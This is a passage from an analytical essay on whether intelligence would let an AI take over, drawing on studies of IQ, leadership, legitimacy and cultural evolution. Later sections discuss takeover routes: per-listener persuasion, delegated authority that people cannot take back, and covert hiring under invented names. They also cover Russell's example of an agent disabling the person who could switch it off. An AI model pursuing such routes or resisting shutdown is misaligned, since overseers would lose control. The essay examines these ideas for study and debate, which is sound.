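Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda (2018), in *Talent vs Luck*, find a similar mismatch using a very different method. They simulated 40-year careers for 1,000 people who all began with 10 units of capital. Talent was normally distributed, with a mean of 0.6 and an SD of 0.1. Lucky and unlucky events moved around at random. An unlucky event halved the capital of anyone it reached, while a lucky event doubled it with a probability equal to the person's talent.

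In one typical run, the richest person had a talent of 0.61 and finished with 2,560 units, while the most talented person had a talent of 0.89 and finished with less than 1. Over 100 runs, people with a talent above 0.8 came first only 3% of the time. On average, however, the most talented people had about 63 units, compared with 33 for people of ordinary talent.

Pluchino and his co-authors then ran the simulation 10,000 times and plotted the talent of the winners. The number of winners peaks at a talent of about 0.67. They argue that the curve would keep rising if talent were the main cause of success, and they treat the peak as proof that luck matters more. But the curve shows how many winners there are at each level of talent, so it falls at the high end partly because few people are that talented.

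Dividing the curve for winners by the curve for the population corrects this. A person with a talent of 0.8 is about three times as likely to come first as a person with a talent of 0.6. The chance keeps rising up to a talent of about 0.95, which is 3.5 SD above the mean. Pluchino and colleagues accept that a talented individual has better odds, so the disagreement is over what the peak proves.

The simulation also can't measure how much luck matters in real life. In the model, talent helps people use good luck but never protects them from bad luck, and everyone gets the same number of opportunities on average. A clever person who could avoid some misfortunes or find more opportunities would do much better than the model allows.

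### Why successful people make a misleading sample

Studying only presidents, generals and tycoons can also mislead us about how intelligence relates to other traits. Suppose that intelligence and charm are independent in the population, that they help people gain power equally, and that the 1% of people with the highest total become leaders. Among those leaders, the correlation between intelligence and charm is about −0.8, because anyone with little of one trait needs a lot of the other to qualify. An observer who knew only leaders would wrongly conclude that intelligence makes people less charming.

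Real abilities tend to be positively correlated. Among Finnish conscripts, Terviö found a correlation of 0.41 between cognitive scores and scores on a personality test that covered qualities such as self-confidence and motivation to lead. Even with that correlation, choosing the top 1% by the total of the two scores would produce a correlation of about −0.6 within the chosen group. Luck in the selection would weaken this negative correlation.

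This can also make intelligence look useless or harmful in the job. A minister of modest intelligence probably reached the cabinet because of unusual strengths in other areas, and those strengths continue to help. So the cleverer ministers may perform no better than their colleagues, even though intelligence improved everyone's chances of becoming a minister.

Grace noted that Mensa is not a major force in the world, and Lewis also mentions the generally modest achievements of people in high-IQ societies. But he warns of adverse selection, since the people who join may be less successful than equally intelligent people who do not. A senior minister with an IQ of 150, for example, has less reason to seek recognition for a test score.

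Selection can even cause average ability to fall at the very top. In a simple model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), the average skill of the people who survive selection first rises and can later fall, even though skill is unrelated to risk-taking. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, examined how chance and self-reinforcing success weaken the link between performance and ability. An extreme result can be a sign that someone worked in a field where early luck multiplies, and success in such a field is weaker evidence of ability. If this happened among the best-paid Swedes, their slightly lower scores do not mean that high intelligence held anyone back.

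### Unreliable scores and too few cases

IQ scores become unreliable beyond about 3 or 4 SD from the mean, so the IQ of 160 in the worked example is not a definite quantity. Many tests have a ceiling, so everyone who answers nearly all the questions correctly gets much the same score. Test designers also estimate how rare each score is by testing a sample of the population. A sample of 2,000 people would contain about three with an IQ of 145 or above and most likely nobody at 160, so scores that high depend on extrapolation.

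Very high scores also tend to overstate ability, because the people who get them have usually been lucky on the day as well as able. If real differences between people account for 90% of the variation in scores, someone who scores 160 has an expected true score of about 154. The standard of comparison also changes over time. The average mark of Finnish conscripts on the army's nine-point scale should be 5, but it had risen to 5.87 before the army reset the scale, apparently in 1996.

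Most statements about the IQs of very powerful people are guesses. Lewis places the highest earners 3 to 4 standard deviations above the mean, with Bill Gates as an example at about 4, but he cites no test results. Even if he is right about Gates, around 10,000 Americans would be at least as intelligent, and almost none of them are nearly as rich.

History also provides very few cases. Suppose we had reliable IQ scores for 100 people who were each the most powerful person of their time, and the worked example applied to all of them. With a correlation of 0.3, there would be a 25% chance that none of the 100 had an IQ of 160 or more. With a correlation of 0.1, the chance would be about 96%. Finding no such outliers would therefore favour the weaker correlation by a factor of only about four. But nobody tested Augustus or Genghis Khan, so we do not even know whether the most powerful people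 in history included any outliers.

### Where the other 91% comes from

The calculation partly supports the sceptics. At a correlation of 0.3, IQ accounts for only 9% of the variation in power. The average person with an IQ of 160 is more powerful than about 88% of the population, perhaps as powerful as a successful dentist. To become the most powerful person in the world, someone with that IQ would need roughly another 5 SD of advantage from family, money, allies, timing and other abilities. People who expect an AI takeover have to explain why an AI would not need these things, or how it would get them.

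Some of the remaining 91% is intelligence in the broad sense, so a measure of all the relevant abilities would correlate more strongly with power. But it would probably still leave a lot unexplained, as the combination of test score, interview rating and height did for Swedish chief executives.

Believers can also reply that the share of variation a cause explains depends on how much that cause varies. Height would explain far more of the results in basketball if some players were 12 feet tall. Similarly, if people differed ten times as much in IQ, while each point had the same effect on power and everything else stayed the same, IQ would account for about 91% of the variation in power instead of 9%. So a very large difference in intelligence could still have a very large effect on power, despite the low correlation among humans.

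This reply is statistically correct, but it assumes that the slope stays the same at levels of intelligence no human has reached, which human data cannot confirm. Even if it does, at a slope of 0.3 an agent with only average resources and luck would have to be 21 SD above the human mean in intelligence to be as powerful as the most powerful human. That corresponds to an IQ of 415, which has no real meaning because the IQ scale only ranks people. Matching the most powerful human would also fall short of a takeover, since no human has ever controlled the world.

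## What stops a very intelligent person from gathering followers and authority?

Almost everyone who has much power depends on other people's cooperation. Generals need soldiers, and ministers need officials to carry out their decisions. A brilliant person who wants power therefore needs followers, and according to one psychological theory, very high intelligence makes them harder to find.

### Simonton's theory of influence

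In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that a person's influence over a group depends on how far their intelligence exceeds the group's average. *Abstracts 1-199*, a catalogue of his papers, describes four mathematical models, which he built by adding one assumption at a time. Intelligence follows a bell curve within the group. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which the leader's intelligence exceeds the group mean, and let F(z) be the share of the group that ranks below the leader.

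In the superiority model, a person's influence is F(z), the share of the group they outrank in intelligence. Someone at the mean outranks 50% of the group, someone 1 SD above it 84%, and someone 2 SD above it 98%. Influence never falls as intelligence rises, but it hardly grows beyond an IQ of about 120 because few people are left to outrank.

The comprehension model adds that people can follow someone only if that person is not too far above them in intelligence. Antonakis, House and Simonton explain in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017) that very intelligent people tend to propose complicated solutions and speak in complicated ways, and can seem too cerebral to represent the group. Simonton set the limit at about 1 SD, so the potential followers of a leader z SDs above the mean are the people between z − 1 and z. Their share of the population is F(z)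 − F(z−1), where F is the cumulative normal distribution. That share is largest, at 38%, when the leader is half an SD above the mean, with an IQ of about 108.

The criticism model brings in rivals. People more intelligent than the leader, a share of 1 − F(z), can find fault with the leader's proposals and offer better ones. Influence is the share who can follow the leader minus the share who can outdo the leader:

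[F(z) − F(z−1)] − [1 − F(z)] = 2F(z) − F(z−1) − 1

This expression peaks where its slope is zero. The slope of F at any point is the height of the bell curve there, φ, so the peak is where 2φ(z) = φ(z−1). Since φ(z) is proportional to e^(−z²/2), the ratio of φ(z−1) to φ(z) is e^(z − ½). This ratio equals 2 when z = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.19. In a group with an average IQ of 100, the most influential person would have an IQ of about 118.

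| Leader's distance above the group mean | Can follow the leader | Can outdo the leader | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 SD | 34.1% | 50.0% | −15.9% |
| 0.5 SD | 38.3% | 30.9% | +7.4% |
| 1.2 SD | 30.6% | 11.5% | +19.1% |
| 2 SD | 13.6% | 2.3% | +11.3% |
| 3 SD | 2.1% | 0.1% | +2.0% |

In the model, a person three standard deviations above the mean has almost no critics and almost no followers. The model therefore predicts that groups will ignore geniuses more than they oppose them.

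The limit of 1 SD is an assumption, but the position of the peak hardly depends on it. If people can follow someone up to c standard deviations above them, the peak is at c/2 + (ln 2)/c, which stays between 1.18 and 1.35 for any c from 0.7 to 2. The weight given to critics matters more. If critics count w times as much as followers, the peak is at ½ + ln(1 + w), which rises from 0.5 SD when w is 0 to about 1.9 SD when w is 3. Simonton expects a smaller gap between leader and group when the group mainly wants social and emotional support, and a larger one when it has a difficult task.

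In the stratification model, groups differ in average intelligence. A national parliament has more intelligent members than a juvenile gang, so its best leader will be more intelligent too. Simonton puts the gap between leader and group at 8 to 20 IQ points. With a gap of 18 points, someone with an IQ of 145 would be best suited to lead a group with an average of 127, which only about one person in 28 reaches. On this theory, exceptionally intelligent people should lead research institutes more often than countries. Robert Oppenheimer's wartime leadership of the Los Alamos laboratory fits this prediction.

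### A test on middle managers

The first direct test came 32 years after the theory. Antonakis and colleagues studied 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies. About eight people, mainly subordinates but also peers and a boss, rated each manager. Personnel departments supplied the raters' names, so managers could not choose their friends. The managers were also supposed to take a 12-minute intelligence test, but the researchers obtained scores for only 171.

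The researchers assumed that the average subordinate had an IQ of about 106, based on the test publisher's figures for office workers. They added 18 points to this and predicted that ratings would peak at an IQ of 124. After accounting for personality, age, sex, company, country and year, they found that ratings rose steeply with IQ at around 106, peaked near 120 and were falling by 128.

This pattern appeared in eight of the ten leadership styles that people associate with effective leaders, such as inspiring staff or helping them past obstacles. The researchers had also expected very intelligent managers to get higher ratings for harmful styles, such as neglecting their staff, but found no such effect. *Very intelligent people make less effective leaders* (Fradera, 2017) concludes that these managers were struggling to use the good styles rather than falling into bad habits.

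Personality, age and sex explained some of the differences in ratings. Adding IQ as a straight-line relation explained only about 0.5 percentage points more, and allowing the line to curve explained a further 3.4 points.

However, the evidence for a decline comes from few people. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about 40 of the 171 managers were above the peak, and about ten were above 128. The researchers also fitted a parabola, which must eventually fall if it flattens, so ratings that only level off could appear to decline. Brown, Wai and Chabris found no disadvantage to high scores in far larger samples, although they looked at outcomes such as education, work and health. Both findings could be correct if very high intelligence makes managers less popular with their colleagues but does not damage their careers.

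The test was also less strict than the closeness of 120 to 124 suggests, because a peak anywhere from about 114 to 126 would have fitted some version of the theory. Antonakis and colleagues suggest that they may have overestimated the subordinates' average IQ, or that the managers' jobs were more about people than tasks. They never measured the subordinates' intelligence, so they could not test whether the peak moves with the group's average, which is the part of the theory that matters most for outliers.

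### Popular leaders and effective leaders

The raters judged how the managers seemed to lead, and nobody measured what the managers' teams achieved. Antonakis and colleagues stress this difference and believe that intelligence matters a great deal for objective results, especially in senior posts. In Scientific American's *Why People Dislike Really Smart Leaders*, Paul Sackett, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, says it would be wrong to conclude that companies should not hire leaders with high IQs. He thought the study showed a need to find out what such leaders do that lowers their ratings.

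Among American presidents, intelligence is also related differently to performance and popularity. Antonakis and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between presidents' estimated intelligence and historians' ratings of their performance, yet the brightest presidents won by the narrowest margins. They quote the psychologist Cecil Gibb's cynical remark that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand".

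*Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* (Simonton, 2018) found a correlation of 0.56 between presidents' performance and Intellectual Brilliance, a trait that includes curiosity, inventiveness and wide interests as well as intelligence. The correlation with estimated IQ alone was only 0.31 to 0.34. John Quincy Adams has the highest estimated IQ of any president, at 165 to 175, but historians usually rate him only slightly above average. They usually place Thomas Jefferson, whose estimated IQ is 145 to 160, in the top four.

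These comparisons are observational, and most of the presidents died before IQ tests existed. Simonton's raters read biographical extracts with the names removed, but the biographers knew how each presidency had turned out and may have described successful presidents as more brilliant.

Hereditary monarchs, unlike presidents, did not have to win anyone's approval to take office. Among 342 European monarchs, Simonton found a correlation of 0.67 between rated intelligence and rated leadership. The raters knew whom they were judging, which probably inflated the figure. Still, the results for presidents and monarchs suggest that intelligence may help people use power more than it helps them get it.

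Antonakis and colleagues expect leadership ratings to peak at a much higher level of intelligence for chief executives than for middle managers, and possibly not to decline at all. In EHS Today's *Are You Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Antonakis says that intelligence matters more the more strategic a post is. This fits the Swedish data, in which a man's chance of running a large company kept rising up to the top band of test scores. But most people have to succeed as middle managers before they can run a company. Antonakis's business school, HEC Lausanne, asks whether low ratings from subordinates and peers could hold back very intelligent people who would do well at the top. If so, some of them lose their chance of power at a stage where being likeable matters more than strategy.

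### An AI that adapts to each listener

The comprehension limit comes from the way leaders communicate, so a good enough communicator might avoid it. Antonakis recommends that clever leaders use metaphors and speak charismatically, as Barack Obama did. But a single message for a mixed audience has to be a compromise. A simplified message may seem condescending to less intelligent listeners and unsophisticated to more intelligent ones. Simonton therefore assumes that leaders do not simplify what they say.

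An AI system that talks to each person separately does not need to compromise, because it can give an engineer a technical argument and her neighbour a plain one. Antonakis and colleagues accept that if everyone understood and accepted a leader's message, comprehension would stop mattering and the superiority model would apply. In the formula, everyone below the leader becomes a potential follower, so the term F(z−1) disappears and influence becomes 2F(z) − 1, which never falls as z rises. For a leader 3 SD above the mean, this change raises influence from 2% to 99.7%.

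Nearly all of that gain comes from better communication. Once a system can reach everyone, raising its intelligence from 3 SD above the mean to any higher level adds at most another 0.3 percentage points. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect that an AI could attract far more followers than a human genius, but not that the AI's influence would keep growing as it became more intelligent. The theory also covers only rank, so it leaves out anything a more intelligent system could do besides impressing people, such as inventing a weapon.

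Even an AI that communicated perfectly would face obstacles to gathering followers. People prefer leaders who seem representative of their group, and an AI is not a member of any human group. Listeners can compare what it has told them and notice incompatible promises. They can also ask a rival AI to check its claims, and a rival of similar ability could expose errors that no human would notice, even if the first AI were more intelligent than every human.

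Understanding someone is also different from obeying them. Patients often follow a doctor's advice without understanding the reasons for it, and voters reject politicians whose messages they understand. Both decisions depend a lot on trust.

### Power that other people grant

Trust is also central to Patel's explanation of political power. He writes that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and the government gives him a lot of authority. Someone with an identical brain but no office would have very little of this power.

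Granted power depends on credentials that other people accept. A bank releases money to whoever has the right password and documents, and soldiers obey the officer their army recognises. An election result, a birth certificate or even an upper-class accent can also be a credential. These credentials do not make anyone more intelligent, and a more intelligent person who lacks them does not get the power.

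Intelligence can help someone gain power within the rules, for example by winning an election, or by getting around them through fraud, hacking or a coup. In computer security, an intruder with an ordinary account may exploit a flaw to gain an administrator's rights, which specialists call privilege escalation. But the people who made the rules can often change them. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment, and someone who seizes a presidential palace still needs officials and soldiers to follow orders.

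Even the right office may not be enough if other people doubt the holder's claim to it. American vice-presidents who became president without winning an election performed worse than elected presidents. Simonton ran three studies to test whether they were less suited to the job or whether other powerful people did not see their authority as legitimate. The results favoured the second explanation. The evidence is limited, because only nine vice-presidents had come to office this way by 1985, but they seem to have been less able than their predecessors to use the same legal powers.

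AI systems start with far fewer ways to gain authority than a human genius has. They cannot stand for office or own a company in their own name, whereas von Neumann could have run for Congress. Many people would also refuse to follow an AI if they knew it was one, however good its arguments were. This is one of the sceptics' strongest points. If power depends mostly on other people granting it, the careers of human geniuses may make an AI's prospects look better than they are.

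But people can let an AI use their own rights and authority. A company that lets an AI system manage its accounts and hire contractors is letting it use the company's legal rights, which requires no change in the law. If a minister approves whatever an AI recommends, the AI is making the decisions even though the minister still holds the office. If automated firms outcompete the rest, as Patel expects, other firms will be under pressure to delegate in the same way.

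Delegation of this kind is not a takeover as long as people can take back the authority they gave the system. It becomes more like one if taking it back would be too disruptive, for instance because nobody in the company still knows how to do the work, or if the system can prevent it. An AI's lack of legal rights would then offer little protection.

People might also follow an AI without knowing that it is one. Passwords, documents and signatures do not prove that a human is using them, so an AI could hire people by email under an invented name. It could also work through a human who took the credit for its ideas. Secrecy is risky, however, because discovery could end the arrangement at once, and more people might discover it in a larger organisation. Hidden influence therefore seems better suited to raising money or obtaining small favours than to commanding an army, unless the AI works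 through someone who already commands one.

### Do the most intelligent want power?

Some gifted people have no followers because they never look for any. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun argue that intelligence helps in reaching goals but does not supply them. Humans want to survive and dominate because natural selection favoured those drives in their ancestors, but AI systems never went through that process. They point to female Asian elephants, which are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. They also claim that people who seek power are "rarely the smartest among us", but give no data.

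Even if that claim is true, it does not show that intelligent people avoid power, because the most intelligent would be a small minority of ambitious people anyway. Ability and ambition may even go together, since Finnish conscripts' cognitive scores correlated with their scores on a personality test that covered motivation to lead.

An AI might seek power even without an evolved drive to do so. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public argument about the article. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would find some of the same means useful, such as gaining resources or staying switched on. *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes an example from computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the agent off before it succeeds, but it can press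 a button that disables that person.

Suppose the person switches the agent off with probability p, and nothing else can go wrong. The agent gets the coffee with probability 1 − p if it leaves the button alone, and with certainty if it presses the button. Pressing is therefore the best choice however small p is, even though the agent has no survival instinct and no desire for power.

This result assumes that pressing the button has no downside for the agent. If pressing it lowers the agent's utility by c, where the coffee is worth 1, the agent gains from pressing only when c is smaller than p. Designers could create such a downside by penalising harm to people, but the penalty would have to be large enough and the agent would have to be unable to avoid it. Russell's example shows that an agent can have a reason to disable people without any evolved drive, but not how often real systems would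 have one. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading attempts to prove that artificial agents are likely to seek power face five challenges.

Zador and LeCun themselves write that an AI's intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it. Some people will set goals that require power, such as winning a war or dominating a market. A few ambitious people can fill all the powerful positions in a society while most gifted people do something else. Similarly, a few capable AI systems that sought power could make the world dangerous even if most AI systems did not seek it.

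## Does human power come from individual minds or from societies?

If a person's power depends mostly on other people's cooperation, humanity's power over other animals may also come mostly from cooperation. Believers in an AI takeover usually credit that power to intelligence, as when they compare humans with chimpanzees. The Taipei Times (2024) describes a version called the gorilla problem: humans and gorillas share ancestors from about 10 million years ago, but only humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world.

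The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* finds the chimpanzee comparison fairly compelling, but objects that it is a sample of one. Other pairs of species fit less well. Grace points out that elephants are much more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. The example is not strong, because elephants have little reason to rule gnats, but it shows that greater intelligence does not always lead to control.

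The rival explanation is that humans became powerful by sharing what they learned, accumulating it over generations and cooperating in large numbers. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks and furniture from across the oceans. Much of Bob's power came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. Bob also has banks, instant messaging and the internet to help him deal with other people, whereas Alice had at best an occasional meeting of several tribes. In Grace's view, individual human intelligence without this inheritance gets a person almost nothing ("A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes").

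The writer David Chapman makes a historical version of the argument in *Better without AI*. For hundreds of thousands of years, he writes, humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. The technologies that changed this began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from a rise in innate intelligence.

Chapman overstates how weak early humans were. Hunter-gatherers had fire, spears and boats, and they settled every continent except Antarctica before anyone farmed, while chimpanzees never left tropical Africa. But his main point still holds, because the human population has grown from a few million to eight billion since farming began, and differences in brains cannot explain much of that growth.

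### What apes and explorers lack

*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* summarises the best-known comparison of young humans with other apes, by Herrmann and colleagues. Children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on tasks about the physical world, but much better than chimpanzees and orangutans on tasks about the social world. If human brains were simply better at all kinds of reasoning, the children should have done better on both.

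Two things complicate this result. The study compared toddlers with chimpanzees that were 10 years old on average, and in some other experiments children did better on physical tasks too, according to *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours*. The paper also reports that great apes who watch someone use a tool seem to attend mainly to the result, whereas children can also work out what the person intends and imitate the actions.

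This helps believers more than it first seems to, because the ability to learn from others is part of intelligence in the broad sense. A million chimpanzees living together would not build up a science, because each would fail to pick up most of what the others knew. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) note that the brains of humans and their extinct relatives more than tripled in size in the last few million years, and they model how culture could have driven this growth. In their account, bigger brains let people learn more from each other, and having more to learn made bigger brains more useful. If that is right, nobody can divide human power neatly between brains and culture. Power is more like the product of the two than their sum, so neither Alice, who has a human brain but no culture, nor a chimpanzee in a library is powerful.

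Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues that a good brain can do little without local knowledge. His examples are explorers who died in places where other people lived comfortably. In 1846 ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. All 129 men died in a region where Inuit families found food, clothing and shelter. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills starved in the Australian interior while eating nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare safely. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

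These striking cases are not a fair sample, and the explorers had months to learn what local people had worked out over many generations. Still, they show that intelligent adults in mortal danger could not quickly reinvent that knowledge. But Britain took over both regions anyway, with ships, guns and settlers that no individual explorer could have produced.

### Does a larger population accumulate more?

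Henrich modeled the idea mathematically in 2004 to explain why Tasmania seemed to have lost technologies after rising seas cut it off from Australia about 12,000 to 10,000 years ago. In the model, people in each generation try to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few lucky or gifted learners improve on it. A large population is more likely to include such a learner, so it can maintain skills that a small population gradually loses.

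The version that Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, defend is:

Change in average skill per generation = p × [−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

Learners copy the most skilled person some of the time and their own parents otherwise. Average skill grows only if ln N is greater than α/β − 0.577, where N is the number of people who share knowledge with each other, α is the average loss when someone copies the skill, and β measures how widely the copies vary. When α is 7 times β, the population needs about 620 people to keep the skill. For a harder skill that raises the ratio to 8, it needs about 1,700.

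Individual intelligence does not appear in the formula, but better learners would presumably lose less in copying, which would make α smaller. Reducing α by an amount equal to β has the same effect as multiplying the population by about 2.7. Better learning could therefore make up for a much smaller population, so individual ability matters a good deal even in a model built to explain the importance of population.

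Researchers dispute whether the model describes real societies. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) notes that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points were easy to make by breaking long bones and rubbing the ends on a rough surface. The Tasmanians kept making baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, which were all harder to make.

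Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people in small societies seek out the best teacher, since field studies suggest that they learn mainly from their parents. If they learned only from their parents, p would be zero and skill would never accumulate. Henrich and colleagues reply that people learn from their parents first and later copy someone better. Aka boys in central Africa, for example, learn hunting from great elephant hunters. A smaller p slows the accumulation of skill, but any p above zero leaves the population needed unchanged, because p multiplies the whole expression. This reply answers the objection about parents but not the evidence from Tasmania, which Henrich and colleagues left for a separate paper.

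Tests on real toolkits mostly go against the model. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause, and only two supported an effect of population. One covered 10 groups in Oceania. The other, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), found that larger farming and herding groups had more varied and more complex tools. In four of the six negative studies, complexity was associated only with environmental risk, such as the danger that a food source would fail. Henrich and colleagues object that census size is the wrong measure, because neighbouring groups share ideas and the relevant population is everyone in contact. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test until somebody measures the contact.

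Laboratory experiments have given more support. Henrich and his co-authors cite several in which larger groups became better at tasks such as tying knots and solving jigsaw puzzles. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after seeing those of one, two or four predecessors, but flight distances improved over the generations only when each person had a single predecessor. Seeing more planes may have overwhelmed the participants' working memory, which might not limit a machine in the same way.

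The dispute, though heated, has limited bearing on the chimpanzee comparison because Vaesen and his co-authors do not claim that cleverer individuals explain the growth of technology. The alternative explanations they consider are environmental risk, pressure on resources and specialisation, in which people master a few difficult tasks instead of learning everything. Their criticism does weaken the prediction that a larger population of AI systems would accumulate more knowledge simply because it was larger.

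### Why average scores may matter more for countries

Garett Jones, an economist at George Mason University, argues from economic data that intelligence benefits societies more than the people who have it. In his estimates with Joel Schneider, one more IQ point is associated with about 1% higher wages for an individual, while one more point in a country's average IQ is associated with roughly 6% higher income per person. A 10-point difference would correspond to about 10% higher pay for an individual and about 80% higher income per person for a country.

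National scores also correlate much more strongly with income than individual scores do, but that alone is weak evidence that people benefit from their neighbours' intelligence. If a person's income depended only on their own score and luck, averaging over millions of people would cancel the luck, and average scores would correlate almost perfectly with average incomes. Averaging would not make the slope steeper, though, so it doesn't explain the difference between 1% and 6%.

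Jones attributes this to spillovers, which are benefits to people other than the person with the high score. He argues that people with higher test scores save more, support better economic policies and cooperate more readily. He reviewed experiments at American universities that used a repeated game in which two players do well by cooperating but either can gain by cheating. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average SAT score.

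Spillovers also arise when one mistake can ruin a whole product, as in making semiconductors. If production takes 20 steps and workers get each one right 95% of the time, only 36% of the products work. Raising accuracy to 99% at every step increases that to 82%. Raising it for only one of the 20 workers increases it to about 37%, so most of the gain comes from improving nearly everyone.

People's abilities sometimes benefit their society more than themselves. Richard Trevithick, a pioneer of the high-pressure steam engine, died poor in 1833 and was buried in an unmarked grave. In a study of individual incomes, he would count as evidence that ability brings very little. But Britain had many engineers like him, and they helped it to industrialise and build an empire.

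The national data are much weaker than the individual data from Sweden and Finland. Many of the figures come from a collection by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who used small or unrepresentative samples for some countries and filled gaps with estimates from neighbouring ones. They put the average IQ in sub-Saharan Africa below 70, whereas a review by Jelte Wicherts and colleagues put it at about 80. Tests designed in rich countries may also measure familiarity with tests and schooling, so differences between national averages don't measure innate ability.

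Causation is just as uncertain. Richer countries can afford better food, health care and schools, all of which can raise scores. In many industrial countries, average scores rose by about 3 points a decade during much of the twentieth century, far too fast for genes to explain. Good government could also raise both scores and incomes. Part of the gap between 1% and 6% therefore probably reflects the effect of wealth on scores, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the gap comes from spillovers.

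### Whether groups have an intelligence of their own

Experiments on small groups avoid some of these problems, because researchers can test the members and assign them to groups at random. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups*, gave a range of tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for over 40% of the variation in their scores. This factor correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members and with the intelligence of its cleverest member. Groups did better when their members took turns speaking and read other people's emotions well, and when more of the members were women.

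The group factor also predicted how the groups did on a new task. In one of the two studies, the groups played draughts against a computer, and their results had a correlation of 0.52 with the group factor, compared with 0.18 with the members' average IQ. In the other study, which used a building design task, the correlations were 0.28 and 0.18.

Bates and Gupta (2016) tried to repeat the finding and came to the opposite conclusion, that a group's performance depends mostly on how intelligent its members are. According to a forum summary of their paper, *Smart groups of smart people*, individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences in group performance in three studies with 312 people.

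Pooling the studies has not settled whether the group factor is real. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found that the factor had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on separate tasks, compared with only 0.06 for the members' average IQ. But they advise against accepting the factor yet. Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced it in every attempt, while every attempt by independent researchers had failed at least in part. About 80% of the studies were also too small to detect the relevant correlations reliably. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, reported strong support for the factor from 1,356 groups, but Woolley co-wrote that paper. A later study, *High-performing teams*, found no significant relation between collective intelligence and turn-taking, emotional perceptiveness or the share of women.

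The figure of 0.06 for average IQ is much lower than the correlation with group performance of 0.28 found across three earlier meta-analyses. A correlation of 0.28 is close to the one between IQ and income for individuals. The safest reading is that able members help a group moderately and that its organisation may matter too, though researchers have not shown which kind of organisation helps.

None of these experiments comes close to testing a society. Strangers who spend an hour or two on puzzles cannot build on the discoveries of earlier generations or divide their work among thousands of specialists. If the advantage of human societies comes mainly from these two things, an experiment of this size would miss nearly all of it.

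### One superhuman mind against a society

Grace uses the Manhattan Project to show the problem with comparing a single AI to humanity. Producing the first atomic bombs took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. She thinks particular people may have kept the project from needing twice as much labour, though the most likely candidates were managers more than scientists.

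Even a mind far beyond von Neumann's could not do this much work alone in the same time. A hundred thousand people working for three years do 300,000 years of work, so a system that did as much as a thousand of them would need 300 years. Much of the work was also construction and running factories, which nobody can do just by thinking. We should therefore not expect an AI somewhat more intelligent than any human to invent weapons that outclass those of a whole society. It could buy or use the society's technology, as Bob does, but being twice as clever would get it a larger share of that technology without making the technology twice as good.

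Grace allows an exception. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Adding more mathematicians of the same ability may not help, in which case humanity as a whole is stuck at 9. The first AI to solve a 10 would be only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it would have done something all of humanity could not. The sceptical argument is therefore strong for tasks in which everyone's effort adds up but weak for tasks that depend on the best single idea. Developing a weapon usually involves both kinds of task, and how much a lone superhuman mind could do could depend on the balance between them.

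The importance of society is much less reassuring when the comparison is between human society and a large population of AI systems, which would be a society too. An AI trained on humanity's writings begins with Bob's inheritance, although it may lack skills that people learn by watching each other or that are built into factories. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than humans at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, and copies might pass on what they learn more directly than people can. If a million of them each did the work of one member of the Manhattan Project, they would do 300,000 years of work in about four months, though the factories would still have taken years to build.

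A million copies of one AI model might not be as inventive as a million people. In *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022) argue that a society's rate of innovation depends on its size, how well connected its people are, how faithfully they pass on information, and how diverse their ideas are. A modelling study, *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, likewise finds that groups with separate histories produce additional innovations when they meet. Copies of one model might be numerous and well connected but think too much alike. In Henrich's formula, N stands for independent attempts to improve a skill, so a thousand copies that all make the same mistake would count as one learner.

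AI systems also might not form a society of their own. Grace expects moderately superhuman systems to add to the stock of knowledge that humans use, because they would have no more reason to build a private one than a household has today. Their owners would sell the systems' work and keep the proceeds, so the systems could make humanity much richer while gaining as little for themselves as Trevithick did. To rival human society, they would have to cooperate with each other against human interests and keep some of what they produced. Humans never had to break away from chimpanzees in this way, because the two species never shared an economy.

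## How far can greater skill make up for fewer resources?

An AI that tried to take over would start with far fewer resources than its opponents, who own the factories and data centres and command the armies. In Grace's example, Charlotte is more intelligent than David and may pull ahead if they start with equal resources, but she may never catch up if he starts with far more.

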